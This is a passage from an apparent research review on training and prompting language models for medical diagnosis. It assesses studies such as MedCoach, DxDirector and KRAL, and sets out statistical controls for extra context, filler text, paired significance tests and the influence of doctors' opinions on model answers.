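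The other half was used for reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer, and 0 for a response without reasoning. A penalty kept the model close to its state after the first stage.

| Version | MedQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7% | 55.4% |
| After worked reasoning | 69.0% | 59.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 63.9% |

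On average, the two stages, worked reasoning and reinforcement learning, contributed about equally, but nearly half of the average gain from reinforcement learning came from two small sets of questions on genetics and molecular biology. On MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, worked reasoning added an average of 4.9 points and reinforcement learning added 2.5.

All three versions share a base model, but the second stage used 20,000 problems that the first had not, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning could come from training on more problems. A fairer test would train one version on worked reasoning for all 40,000 problems and compare it with the two-stage version.

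There is some evidence that this type of training carries over to diagnosis. On *ASCENT*, the benchmark of staged cases, the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1 outscored Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size, with and without a stated reason.

### Teaching small steps before whole cases

A small model may struggle to learn long chains of reasoning from a much larger one. MedCoach first breaks the chains into smaller questions and checks the answers against a knowledge graph, so it adds knowledge step by step in both reasoning and training.

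*MedCoach* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to write the reasoning for 1,000 exam questions. A second large model, DeepSeek-V3, acted as the "coach" and split the questions into about 9,000 sub-questions. For about 6,000 of these, it found the passage in the original reasoning that gave the answer. A search then retrieved related facts from PrimeKG, a graph with about 4 million medical relations, and the coach rewrote each passage to agree with the relevant facts.

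The student, Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to answer the sub-questions. It then learned from pairs of answers, one correct and one that the coach had deliberately spoiled with an irrelevant fact, the wrong drug or disease, or a reversed relation, such as an indication turned into a contraindication. For each pair, training reduced

−log σ(*β*[log(*p*(good)/*p*<sub>ref</sub>(good)) − log(*p*(bad)/*p*<sub>ref</sub>(bad))]),

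where *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability before this phase, *β* sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one. In the last phase, the student learned from the complete, corrected chains.

The gains look different if one of the five benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, is left out of the average:

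| Training of the student | MedQA | Average of five | Average without MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Teacher's full reasoning only | 65.2% | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| + sub-questions | 67.6% | 63.8% | 61.8% |
| + knowledge-graph corrections | 71.8% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| + pairs of good and bad answers | 73.7% | 65.0% | 64.9% |

Copying the teacher's reasoning brought the largest gain in the average score, with or without MMLU-Pro. The remaining 2.5 points are harder to attribute. Across all five benchmarks, the sub-questions appear to have helped more than the knowledge graph, but without MMLU-Pro, the sub-questions added nothing and the graph added 2.5 points.

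The intermediate versions may also have been tested on fewer questions than the final version. All eight of their scores on the four larger benchmarks are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with samples of 500 questions, but the final version's scores don't fit this pattern. With samples that small, a half-point gain between intermediate versions means little.

Another experiment gives better evidence for adding knowledge step by step. When Li and colleagues searched the graph with an entire chain of reasoning and rewrote it all at once, the student averaged 59.2%, compared with 62.5% for the uncorrected reasoning. They suggest that the search could not find the right facts for such a long text and that the rewriting removed the teacher's self-corrections. Retrieval systems had similar trouble with long hospital notes.

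The base model and the 1,000 questions stayed the same, but each added phase brought more generated text and more training. Much of the benefit also seems to depend on the coach. When the student coached itself, the average was 63.0%, only half a point above ordinary copying.

The results are weakest on the questions closest to diagnosis, which come from case reports in *The Lancet* and the NEJM. After the full training, the student model's score fell from 61.7% to 57.5% on the *Lancet* questions and rose from 58.9% to 59.5% on the NEJM questions. A second student, Qwen3-4B, did slightly worse on both. These question sets are small, but the results show no sign that the gain on exams carried over to difficult cases.

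### Knowledge in the parameters or in the prompt

Few studies supply the same knowledge through training and through the prompt. *Memorize and Rank* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did so with the definitions of disease codes, the standard labels hospitals use in their records. The task was to predict the codes for a patient's next hospital visit from those of earlier visits. Without definitions, a label such as "250.23" gives the model little information.

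The measure was recall@20, the share of the codes actually recorded at the next visit that appeared among the model's first 20 predictions. With LLaMA2-7B on records from intensive-care patients, the results were:

| Where the definitions were | Recall@20 |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 43.9% |
| In the prompt | 45.0% |
| Learned in a separate training stage | 47.5% |

In the prompt version, the definitions took up so much space that part of the patient's history no longer fitted within the model's length limit. Its 2.5-point deficit therefore reflects the lost history as well as any disadvantage of prompting itself, and a model with a longer limit might narrow or close the gap. The two versions otherwise used the same base model and patient records, but only the trained version had the extra training stage.

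Learning the definitions also mattered less than learning how to use them. The full model was trained to pick out the true codes from groups of similar diseases, and removing that training lowered recall by 10.3 points, about three times the benefit of the definitions. The task is very different from ordinary diagnosis because the model sees no symptoms from the visit it is predicting.

*KRAL* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares training with retrieval for antibiotic treatment rather than diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1 turned 750 pages of hospital guidelines into about 10,000 questions and answers. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model learned from these and then practised with a search tool. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for choosing search terms like those in the reference and for recommending treatment close to the clinicians' choice.

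On real cases from the hospital, KRAL scored 80.8%, ordinary fine-tuning 53.8% and retrieval 53.6%. All three started from the same model. If the test had 26 cases, as the methods section states, the first two scores correspond to 21 and 14 correct answers. A difference of seven cases is suggestive but could shrink a great deal in a larger test. (The results section gives the number of cases as about 100, and the score for retrieval does not match any whole number out of 26.)

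The second test provides even less evidence. On its 56 exam questions about antifungal and antiviral drugs, KRAL led fine-tuning by one question (1.8 points) and retrieval by two questions.

If the fine-tuned control matches KRAL's first stage, practice with the search tool is the likely explanation for the hospital result. But KRAL received more training than the control, and its ablation changed details of the reinforcement learning without removing a whole stage. The guidelines and test cases also came from the same hospital, so the model may have learned local prescribing habits that would be less useful at other hospitals.

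### Starting from a vague complaint

In all these tests, the model started with the facts it needed. *DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DxDirector-7B, which instead starts with a sentence such as "I've been feverish and sweaty at night". The model writes out its reasoning, generates a question, and either answers it from its own knowledge or passes it to a physician. For the invented patient, it might prompt the physician to listen to the heart and then take blood cultures.

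The researchers trained Llama-2-7B in three stages. The first used clinical guidelines and millions of research papers and abstracts. For the second, GPT-4o turned 10,178 licensing-exam questions into consultations that start from a vague complaint, and OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the reasoning for each step. The researchers computed the loss on only the reasoning and questions in some batches, and on only the answers in others, to train planning and recall separately.

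In the third stage, the model proposed three next steps at each point of a case. A step scored 0 if it led to a wrong answer and 10/*γ* if it led to a correct one, where *γ* is the number of requests to the physician. Training then made the higher-scoring steps more likely, using the same type of loss that was used on MedCoach's pairs.

This rule rewards making fewer requests, but it can also favour risky shortcuts. Suppose one plan needs a single request and is right 60% of the time, while another needs three and is always right. The short plan scores 10 when it succeeds and the long one always scores about 3.3, so the short plan would win 60% of the comparisons. To reduce the danger, Xu and colleagues use a separate monitor that stops the model and calls a physician in high-risk situations, though a missed diagnosis may not look like an emergency.

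In the tests, GPT-4o played the physician and released details from the record on request. These are the accuracies for the final diagnosis:

| Cases | DxDirector-7B | Best listed rival |
|---|---|---|
| 22,901 rare-disease cases | 36.2% | 33.0% (o3-mini) |
| 344 complex NEJM cases | 38.4% | 30.8% (GPT-4o) |
| 1,500 cases from *ClinicalBench*, a multi-department benchmark | 63.5% | 47.3% (DeepSeek-R1) |

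DxDirector-7B made about three requests per case, compared with four to eight for the general models. These results are striking for such a small model based on Llama 2, and the samples are too large for chance to plausibly explain the first and third.

The published results compare the finished DxDirector-7B with other models, not with versions of itself that skipped a training stage, so they do not show which stage produced its lead. The other models differed in base model, size and training data. They also received only a prompt explaining the consultation format, whereas DxDirector-7B had practised it on thousands of examples. GPT-4o wrote the vague complaints for both the training and the test cases, which may have made the test more familiar to DxDirector-7B. Training one of the larger models on the same 10,178 consultations would show how much of the lead comes from that practice.

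The results suggest that medical training alone is not enough. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model built on the general model Llama-3-70B, solved 26.8% of the NEJM cases, while Llama solved 25.2%, a difference of about five cases. On *ClinicalBench* it did worse than Llama, solving 32.9% of the cases against 38.9%, so the added medical training had not taught it to gather the facts.

Xu and colleagues also report that DxDirector's diagnoses could replace a specialist's in 60% to 75% of cases in several departments. GPT-4o made that judgement on 160 cases across nine departments, about 18 per department.

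### What general reasoning models changed

General reasoning models receive similar training on a much larger scale, mostly outside medicine. In Xu and colleagues' large comparison of OpenAI models on rare-disease cases, GPT-4o solved 24.1%, o1-preview 30.2% and o3-mini 33.0%. Xu and colleagues credit reasoning ability, which is plausible because the models had to decide what to ask, but the models also differ in other ways. On the NEJM cases, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4o. A cleaner test is to vary the amount of reasoning within a single model, as researchers have done with GPT-5.

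The broadest comparison, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Arya Rao and colleagues, April 2026), covers 21 general models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the models worked through 29 standard cases in sequence during 2025, and medical students scored each stage against the MSD Manual.

Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that all the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information. They did much worse at differential diagnosis, where every model failed to give a fully correct answer to more than 80% of the questions, according to 2 Minute Medicine.

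That measure is strict. If a question required ten separate judgements about which diseases to include, a model that made each one correctly 85% of the time would get the whole list right in only about 20% of cases, a failure rate of 80%. The models seldom produced a perfect list, but a doctor might still have found many of the lists useful.

The study's overall score, PrIME-LLM, also needs care. HealthDay (2026) describes it as the normalised area of a polygon, with accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning as its corners. If the areas have equally spaced axes and a perfect model scores 1, the formula is

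(*r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>3</sub> + *r*<sub>3</sub>*r*<sub>4</sub> + *r*<sub>4</sub>*r*<sub>5</sub> + *r*<sub>5</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub>)/5,

where each *r* is the accuracy in one area. A model with the same accuracy *r* in every area would score *r*². The best score, 0.78, would then correspond to an accuracy of about 88%, and the lowest, 0.64, to 80%.

Newer models generally scored higher. Technology Networks reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest and Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored highest. Reasoning training is one likely cause, but the newer models also differed in data, size and instruction training. Since even the weakest model usually found the final diagnosis, any benefit of reasoning would have to appear mainly in the earlier steps.

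The MedCoach experiments include another test of a CoT instruction on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The instruction raised its average on the five benchmarks from 81.0% to 81.6%, which Li and colleagues cite as part of a consistent benefit from CoT prompting. But the model's ten scores, with and without the instruction, all fit a sample of 101 questions per benchmark, which would make the gain three questions out of 505. The model did slightly better with the instruction on four benchmarks and slightly worse on the fifth. The tested version dates from May 2025, and later reasoning models may respond differently.

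## How can the effect of reasoning or knowledge be separated from the effect of extra context?

When added knowledge or reasoning improves a model's diagnoses, researchers need controls to find out which of the accompanying changes caused the improvement. Each control keeps some of these changes and omits others. Controls can rule out simple explanations but are less exact than they look, because text that a doctor would ignore can still change a model's answer.

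### What else changes, and how to control for it

For the invented man with fever and a new heart murmur, the main side effects and their controls would be:

| What changes | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | Three passages add 600 words | 600 words of irrelevant text in the same place |
| Medical wording | The passages are full of clinical terms | Accurate text about diseases he does not have |
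| Number of candidate diseases | Passages on three diseases suggest that the answer is one of them | The three names without the passages |
| The answer's name | A passage contains "infective endocarditis" | The same passage without the name or its synonyms |
| Facts about the patient | The system asks for blood cultures and gets the result | The same findings in every condition |
| Timing of the knowledge | Passages arrive in three stages | The same passages all at once, or in shuffled order |
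| Answer format | A one-line reply becomes a page of text | The same method of extracting the diagnosis from every reply |
| Number of model calls | The staged prompt needs three calls | Three samples from the simpler prompt, with a majority vote |
| Computation | The model writes 400 tokens instead of five | An equal total number of tokens |

Researchers can make the wrong-disease text by swapping passages between patients. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) shuffled machine-written explanations of predictions so that every case received one written for another. The control text then has the same style and average length as the real text. In a diagnostic study, researchers would also have to check the swaps, since the man with the murmur might receive a passage on rheumatic fever, which partly fits him.

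Removing the diagnosis's name tests for echoing, and a mere mention can have a large effect. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, added one irrelevant sentence to each multiple-choice exam question, such as a remark about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers when "teardrop cells" was an option. Four open models averaged 78.5% when the sentence pointed to the correct option and 40.8% when it pointed to a wrong one. When the researchers blocked the models' attention to the sentence, accuracy was about 65% in both cases. A hint with no medical value was therefore worth about 14 points. (The loss from wrong hints probably overstates the usual effect, because the team had selected the most misleading sentences.)

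Removing the disease's name from the passage also removes the link between the findings and that name, which is part of the knowledge being tested. A model that never learned the name cannot get it from the edited passage, so this control may underestimate the value of the knowledge. Listing the same candidate names in every experimental condition avoids this problem. Any difference must then come from the descriptions or their length.

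Patient facts are hardest to hold constant when a system can request tests, as VeriDx and MAI-DxO can. Giving the system the full record in every condition solves this, but the experiment then no longer measures how well it chooses tests. It also helps to know how well a model does with no record. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about patients and gave them no notes, only the less relevant notes, only the most relevant ones, or all of them. With no notes, the reasoning model QwQ-32B still answered 59% of one set of multiple-choice questions correctly.

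Replies without a readable answer can account for most of the measured difference between prompts, and they may be one reason CoT does worse on clinical text. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested five wordings of a multiple-choice prompt. One lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its replies broke off before giving an answer. With that wording excluded, prompt differences accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including it and counting the broken replies as wrong would have raised this to 70%. Researchers can use a second model call to extract the diagnosis in every condition, and report how many replies contained no readable answer.

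The effect of extra computation is difficult to separate from the effect of extra length. The rows of dots that Wei and colleagues tested did not help with maths problems, but Jang, Yang and Augenstein found that meaningless characters sometimes help (*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, 2025). They put spaces, dots or dashes just before the word "Answer:" in general-knowledge and science questions. Accuracy rose by up to 12.4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, while larger models gained much less. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost every case, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

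### Four conditions on the same 200 patients

The most useful basic design tests reasoning and knowledge separately and together. In this invented example, one model diagnoses the same 200 patients under four conditions:

| | No added knowledge | Added knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 52% (104 patients) | 63% (126) |
| CoT | 56% (112) | 70% (140) |

CoT alone adds 4 points, knowledge alone adds 11, and the two together add 18. Comparing only direct answering with the full system would show the 18-point gain but not where it came from.

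If the two effects simply added up, the combination would score 52 + 4 + 11 = 67%. The other three points, or six patients, are the interaction:

interaction = (both − knowledge) − (CoT − direct) = (70 − 63) − (56 − 52) = 3.

A positive interaction between reasoning and knowledge suggests that the model reasons better when it has the relevant facts, or uses the facts better when it reasons. A negative interaction could mean that the two correct some of the same errors.

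Now suppose that direct answering scores 54% when length-matched irrelevant text is added. The irrelevant text then produces 2 of the 11 points gained by adding knowledge, leaving 63 − 54 = 9 points that the added length doesn't explain.

The CoT row needs the same control, because reasoning might help with any long prompt. If CoT with irrelevant text scored 61%, CoT would add seven points with either kind of text. The interaction would be (70 − 63) − (61 − 54) = 0, so the original three-point interaction would not come from medical knowledge.

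### How certain is a four-point gain?

Because every patient appears in both conditions, the uncertainty in the accuracy difference depends on the patients whose results change. Suppose that, among 200 patients, CoT corrects 20 diagnoses that direct answering got wrong but gets 12 wrong that direct answering got right. The net gain is eight correct diagnoses, or 4 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the differences on individual questions. With *b* corrected cases, *c* spoiled cases and *n* cases in total, the standard error of the gain is approximately

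√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The standard error here is √(32 − 0.32)/200, or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so CoT could be slightly harmful or very useful.

McNemar's test looks at the same 32 patients. If the two prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a correction as a new error, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used to evaluate a Yiddish language model, calculates how often 32 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 12. That happens about 22% of the time, so this gain could easily be chance. The approximate version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the statistic

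(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 49/32 ≈ 1.5,

which gives nearly the same probability.

A gain of the same size would be much more convincing if CoT corrected nine cases and spoiled one, because the exact probability would be about 2%. Studies should therefore publish both counts, but many give only the two accuracies. A reader who has only the 52% and 56% must treat the conditions as separate groups of patients, which widens the interval to about −6 to 14 points.

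The nine-point gain that remains after the length control is more secure than the two-point gain from irrelevant text. If the model diagnoses 30 patients correctly only with the medical passages and 12 only with the irrelevant text, the interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. The two-point gain is a net difference of four patients, which can't reach significance in this test no matter how many diagnoses changed in each direction.

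The interaction is the least certain result because it combines the errors of two comparisons. Suppose that, with knowledge in the prompt, CoT corrects 24 wrong diagnoses and makes 10 correct ones wrong. If the changes in the two comparisons are unrelated, the interval for the three-point interaction runs from about −5 to 11 points. A study would need about 2,800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size. A diagnostic study with a few hundred cases can therefore rarely show that reasoning and knowledge reinforce each other.

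The usual formulas also become unreliable in small samples. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), standard 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If two prompts gave the same result on every patient in a sample of 26, the formula above would produce an interval of zero width, as if the prompts could never differ. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

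### Repeated runs are not new patients

A model that samples its answers may diagnose the same patient correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. In an example by Miller, where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and answering it four times cuts it by half. Repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance in this example, because the rest depends on which questions are in the test.

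*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how large a difference between models' scores must be to be significant on a programming test with 164 questions. The threshold is about 11 points when each model answers each question once and the analysis ignores pairing. Pairing lowers it to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

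Testing a model ten times on 200 patients provides less evidence than testing it once on 2,000. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a test's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A hospital needs the second figure, which is more uncertain. The same problem arises when a study turns one patient into several vignettes or scores several stages of one case. Miller found that the correct standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage was three times the ordinary one.

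Researchers sometimes set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, to zero so that it gives the same answer each time. This can hide uncertainty, because a patient whom the model would otherwise diagnose correctly in only 55% of runs may then always count as a success. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes further safeguards that could also be used in a diagnostic study. In a null test, researchers compare two sets of answers from the same model and prompt, which should differ only by chance. In a positive control, they make a change with a known effect and check that the experiment detects it. They also decide in advance how small a difference must be to treat it as no difference. If that limit were three points, researchers could not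 conclude from the interval of −1.5 to 9.5 either that CoT helps or that it makes no difference.

### Trying many prompts

A researcher who tries ten CoT prompts and reports the best one will usually find a gain even if all ten are equally good. Messing gives the expected inflation as

E[max(*Z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Z<sub>K</sub>*)] × *σ*,

where *K* is the number of versions tried, each *Z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores due to noise. For ten versions the first term is about 1.5. If *σ* is two points, the best prompt will score about three points too high on average, which would account for most of the four-point gain in the example.

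To avoid this, researchers can choose the prompts using a separate set of patients, or average the results over several wordings. They should also try the same number of prompts for each condition, because comparing the best of ten CoT prompts with the first direct prompt tried favours CoT.

Making many comparisons within one study causes a similar problem. The four conditions and the irrelevant-text control allow ten pairwise comparisons. If these were independent and no condition had an effect, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tested the same samples at several context lengths and used the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten comparisons, this correction requires the smallest *p* value to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. Once one fails, it and all larger *p* values are treated as non-significant.

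### Irrelevant text is not a neutral baseline

A length control works only if the added text does nothing but take up space, but the evidence for this is mixed. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens inserted, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Blank space of the same length lowered GPT-4o's score on such problems by only one point and Claude 3.5's by nearly 68, so a control that works for one model may fail for another.

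Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that the type of filler matters more than its length. Five small models had to find a four-digit code in a long text. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence. When the text contained similar statements about codes, some of them contradictory, the model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) similarly found that adding enough harmless text to more than double the length of each item barely changed the success rate.

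Two seemingly cleaner fillers, blank space and hidden text, lowered scores more than visible text did. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on general-knowledge questions without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. In the code task, Liu also hid the filler from the model while keeping the gap it left, which lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens. The same filler did not lower the score when the model could read it. He recommends visible, neutral text as the control. His experiments involved looking up a code or answering exam questions with small models, so a diagnostic study would need to test its own filler first.

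Irrelevant text is riskier when it mentions illness. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, took a question about a drowsy man who smelled of alcohol and added a sentence about his aunt's friend, who carried candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o then diagnosed low blood sugar instead of alcohol intoxication. Across the models tested, such sentences lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%, and telling the models to ignore irrelevant information did not significantly help.

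The instructions can also make a control misleading. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model was given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context. It declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages and a different instruction. Even a mediocre passage would look extremely valuable compared with that control.

The same distortion can happen on a smaller scale. If irrelevant text lowered the invented model's accuracy from 52% to 46%, and medical passages raised it to 63%, the passages would appear to add 17 points compared with the irrelevant text, but only 11 compared with the plain prompt. Researchers should therefore also report the comparison with the plain prompt, and use more than one kind of filler.

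Text about the wrong disease has a stronger bias because it suggests a specific wrong answer. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) gave a model solutions to unrelated problems as a length-matched placebo. Of the 192 wrong outputs, 104 matched the answer to one of those problems. A model could copy "psoriasis" from a control passage in the same way. Longer misleading passages can also do more harm. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), they did so for GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B on medical questions, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.

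A partial solution is to use real passages that fit the question less well as the extra context. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general reading questions. The model Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time when given only the correct passage, and 24.5% of the time when 19 similar passages were added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less similar passages of the same length raised the score to 30.5%. The researchers had removed any added passage that contained the answer, so copying from those passages cannot explain the improvement. Most of the loss remained, and could have come from the length, the four similar passages still in the prompt, or both.

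Researchers can adjust for length statistically instead of adding filler. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) included each vignette's word count in a regression, and two of the main effects kept more than 92% of their size. This works only when lengths overlap between conditions. If every prompt with medical knowledge is 600 words longer than every prompt without it, a regression can't separate the effect of the knowledge from the effect of length.

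## What have experiments that control for context found?

In the few medical experiments with suitable controls, the content of the added text mattered more than its length. But the largest gains came from text that contained the correct diagnosis, so the models may have repeated that diagnosis instead of reasoning better. Several experiments added findings about the patient but no medical knowledge, and none used all the controls.

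### A doctor's opinion in the prompt

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a doctor's opinion changes a model's diagnosis. They made vignettes from 61 NEJM cases and gave them to eight models. Most of these models can reason for longer or shorter periods before answering, which made 21 variants in all. Each variant diagnosed every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

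| Condition | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Model alone | The vignette |
| Expert reasoning | The vignette, a list of possible diagnoses that included the correct one, and the next steps that led to it |
| Misleading reasoning | The vignette, the same list without the correct diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose |

The instructions told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor. The model answered with a ranked list of three to seven diagnoses, and GPT-5.1 checked whether the list included the correct one.

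Expert reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. All 21 variants gained significantly, from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting to 44.2 for Qwen3-80B without reasoning. Misleading reasoning lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and 14 variants lost significantly. The losses varied widely:

| Model | Change after misleading reasoning (points) |
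|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | −11.7 |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | −3.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low and high settings | −0.7 and +0.2 |

Every false diagnosis on the misleading list was also on the expert list. Leaving out the correct diagnosis and suggesting worse next steps was enough to make GPT-4o drop diagnoses it had found on its own. This is possibly because an answer could include at most seven diseases, so each disease a model took from the doctor's list left less room for its own ideas.

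The misleading text also affected which tests and treatments the models proposed. Of the misleading steps that doctors rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition rate for all variants from 32.1% to 5.3%, while retaining 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps. Compared with asking the model once, this filter would help less than these figures suggest, because the 32.1% counts every step that appeared in any of the 20 runs, and a single run would include only some of them.

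### Echoing or better reasoning?

The expert and misleading texts have the same format and should be similar in length, so comparing them controls for both. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 25.8 points more often after the expert text than after the misleading text (20.4 + 5.4). That gap must come from the name of the correct diagnosis, the better next steps or both.

Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from expert reasoning combines better reasoning with echoing of the expert, and that their design cannot separate the two. The answers show clear signs of copying. Without the expert's list of diagnoses, a typical model shared at least three diagnoses with it in 65.8% of its answers. With the list, it did so in 93.5%, despite the instruction not to mimic the doctor.

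The correct diagnosis also ranked first more often in all 21 variants. This could reflect better reasoning, since copying the list would not determine which disease to rank first. It could also reflect an easier task, since the list turns an open case into something close to a multiple-choice question. Chai and Zomorrodi's prompts had the same problem because they supplied the correct answers to earlier steps.

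A fourth condition, which gave the expert's next steps but left the correct diagnosis out of the list, would have measured part of the benefit that does not come from seeing the correct diagnosis named. The next steps could still hint at the diagnosis, though. For the invented man with fever and a new heart murmur, advice to take blood cultures and scan the heart valves suggests endocarditis.

Another experiment gives further evidence that length did not cause the losses. The researchers lengthened the misleading text slightly by adding a statement of doubt that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". GPT-5 without reasoning then recovered the 10.4 points it had lost. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had fallen from 70.5% to 67.3%, rose to 73.0%. Expert reasoning still helped when the same statement was added to it. The weight a model gives to the doctor's reasoning therefore seems to matter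 a great deal.

Text from real doctors can reduce diagnostic accuracy more. In an earlier trial, 28 doctors had written their opinions on six cases. Lopez and colleagues took the 25 opinions that lacked both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it, and gave each to GPT-4o 20 times. The model included the correct diagnosis in 482 of 500 answers without the opinions and in 306 of 500 with them. Almost all of the drop came from one case, which fell from 162 of 180 answers to 4, while three other cases stayed at 100%.

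The effects are so uneven that the significance tests on the 61 NEJM cases probably overstate the certainty. The tests account for some cases being harder than others, but they assume that the doctor's text has the same effect in every case. Gemini 3 Flash's loss of 2.9 points is significant by these tests, although it equals fewer than two of the 61 cases.

### More reasoning within one model

Comparing GPT-5 variants isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models. When GPT-5 worked alone, its answers included the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time with reasoning off and up to 82.5% with it on, a gain of about four cases in 61. The medium and high reasoning settings performed about equally well.

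The effect on the first-ranked diagnosis was larger. GPT-5 put the correct disease first in 43.9% of answers at the minimal reasoning setting and 58.0% at the low setting, and higher settings added little more. Every variant received the same vignette, so neither extra context nor echoing explains this gain. It could come from the content of the reasoning or from the extra computation, and the experiment does not show which.

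Reasoning also made GPT-5 harder to mislead, reducing its loss from 10.4 to between 1.7 and 4.4 points. Qwen3-80B showed a similar pattern, although its two versions differ in training as well as in reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent trend as its reasoning budget grew, so longer reasoning does not reliably protect every model.

Resistance to a doctor's suggestion is a drawback when the doctor is right. In a separate test, the model chose a diagnosis and then received a counterargument, which favoured the correct disease if the model had been wrong and a plausible alternative if it had been right. Without reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the correction for 86.4% of its wrong answers and abandoned 45.7% of its right ones. With reasoning, these figures fell to about 27% and 6%, so a doctor who had noticed the model's mistake would usually have failed to change its answer.

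GPT-4o was at the other extreme. It accepted every correction, but it also gave up 97.0% of its right answers.

Lopez and colleagues also varied the argument, presenting the wrong diagnosis either with supporting findings from the case or as a bare claim. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned more of its right answers when the argument included findings (45.7%) than when it was a bare claim (16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning 42.9% with the findings and 73.9% with the bare claim. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine a stated argument more critically but treat a bare claim as a doctor's authoritative judgement, though they did not test this explanation.

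### Irrelevant text in place of retrieved text

In *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the most direct control for retrieval, replacing the retrieved text with irrelevant text. Their system, AdaRAG-CT, writes reports on chest CT scans. When the model signals for retrieval, it drafts its next sentence, and the system uses the draft to search sentences from earlier patients' reports. The model then rewrites the draft with three of those sentences in its prompt.

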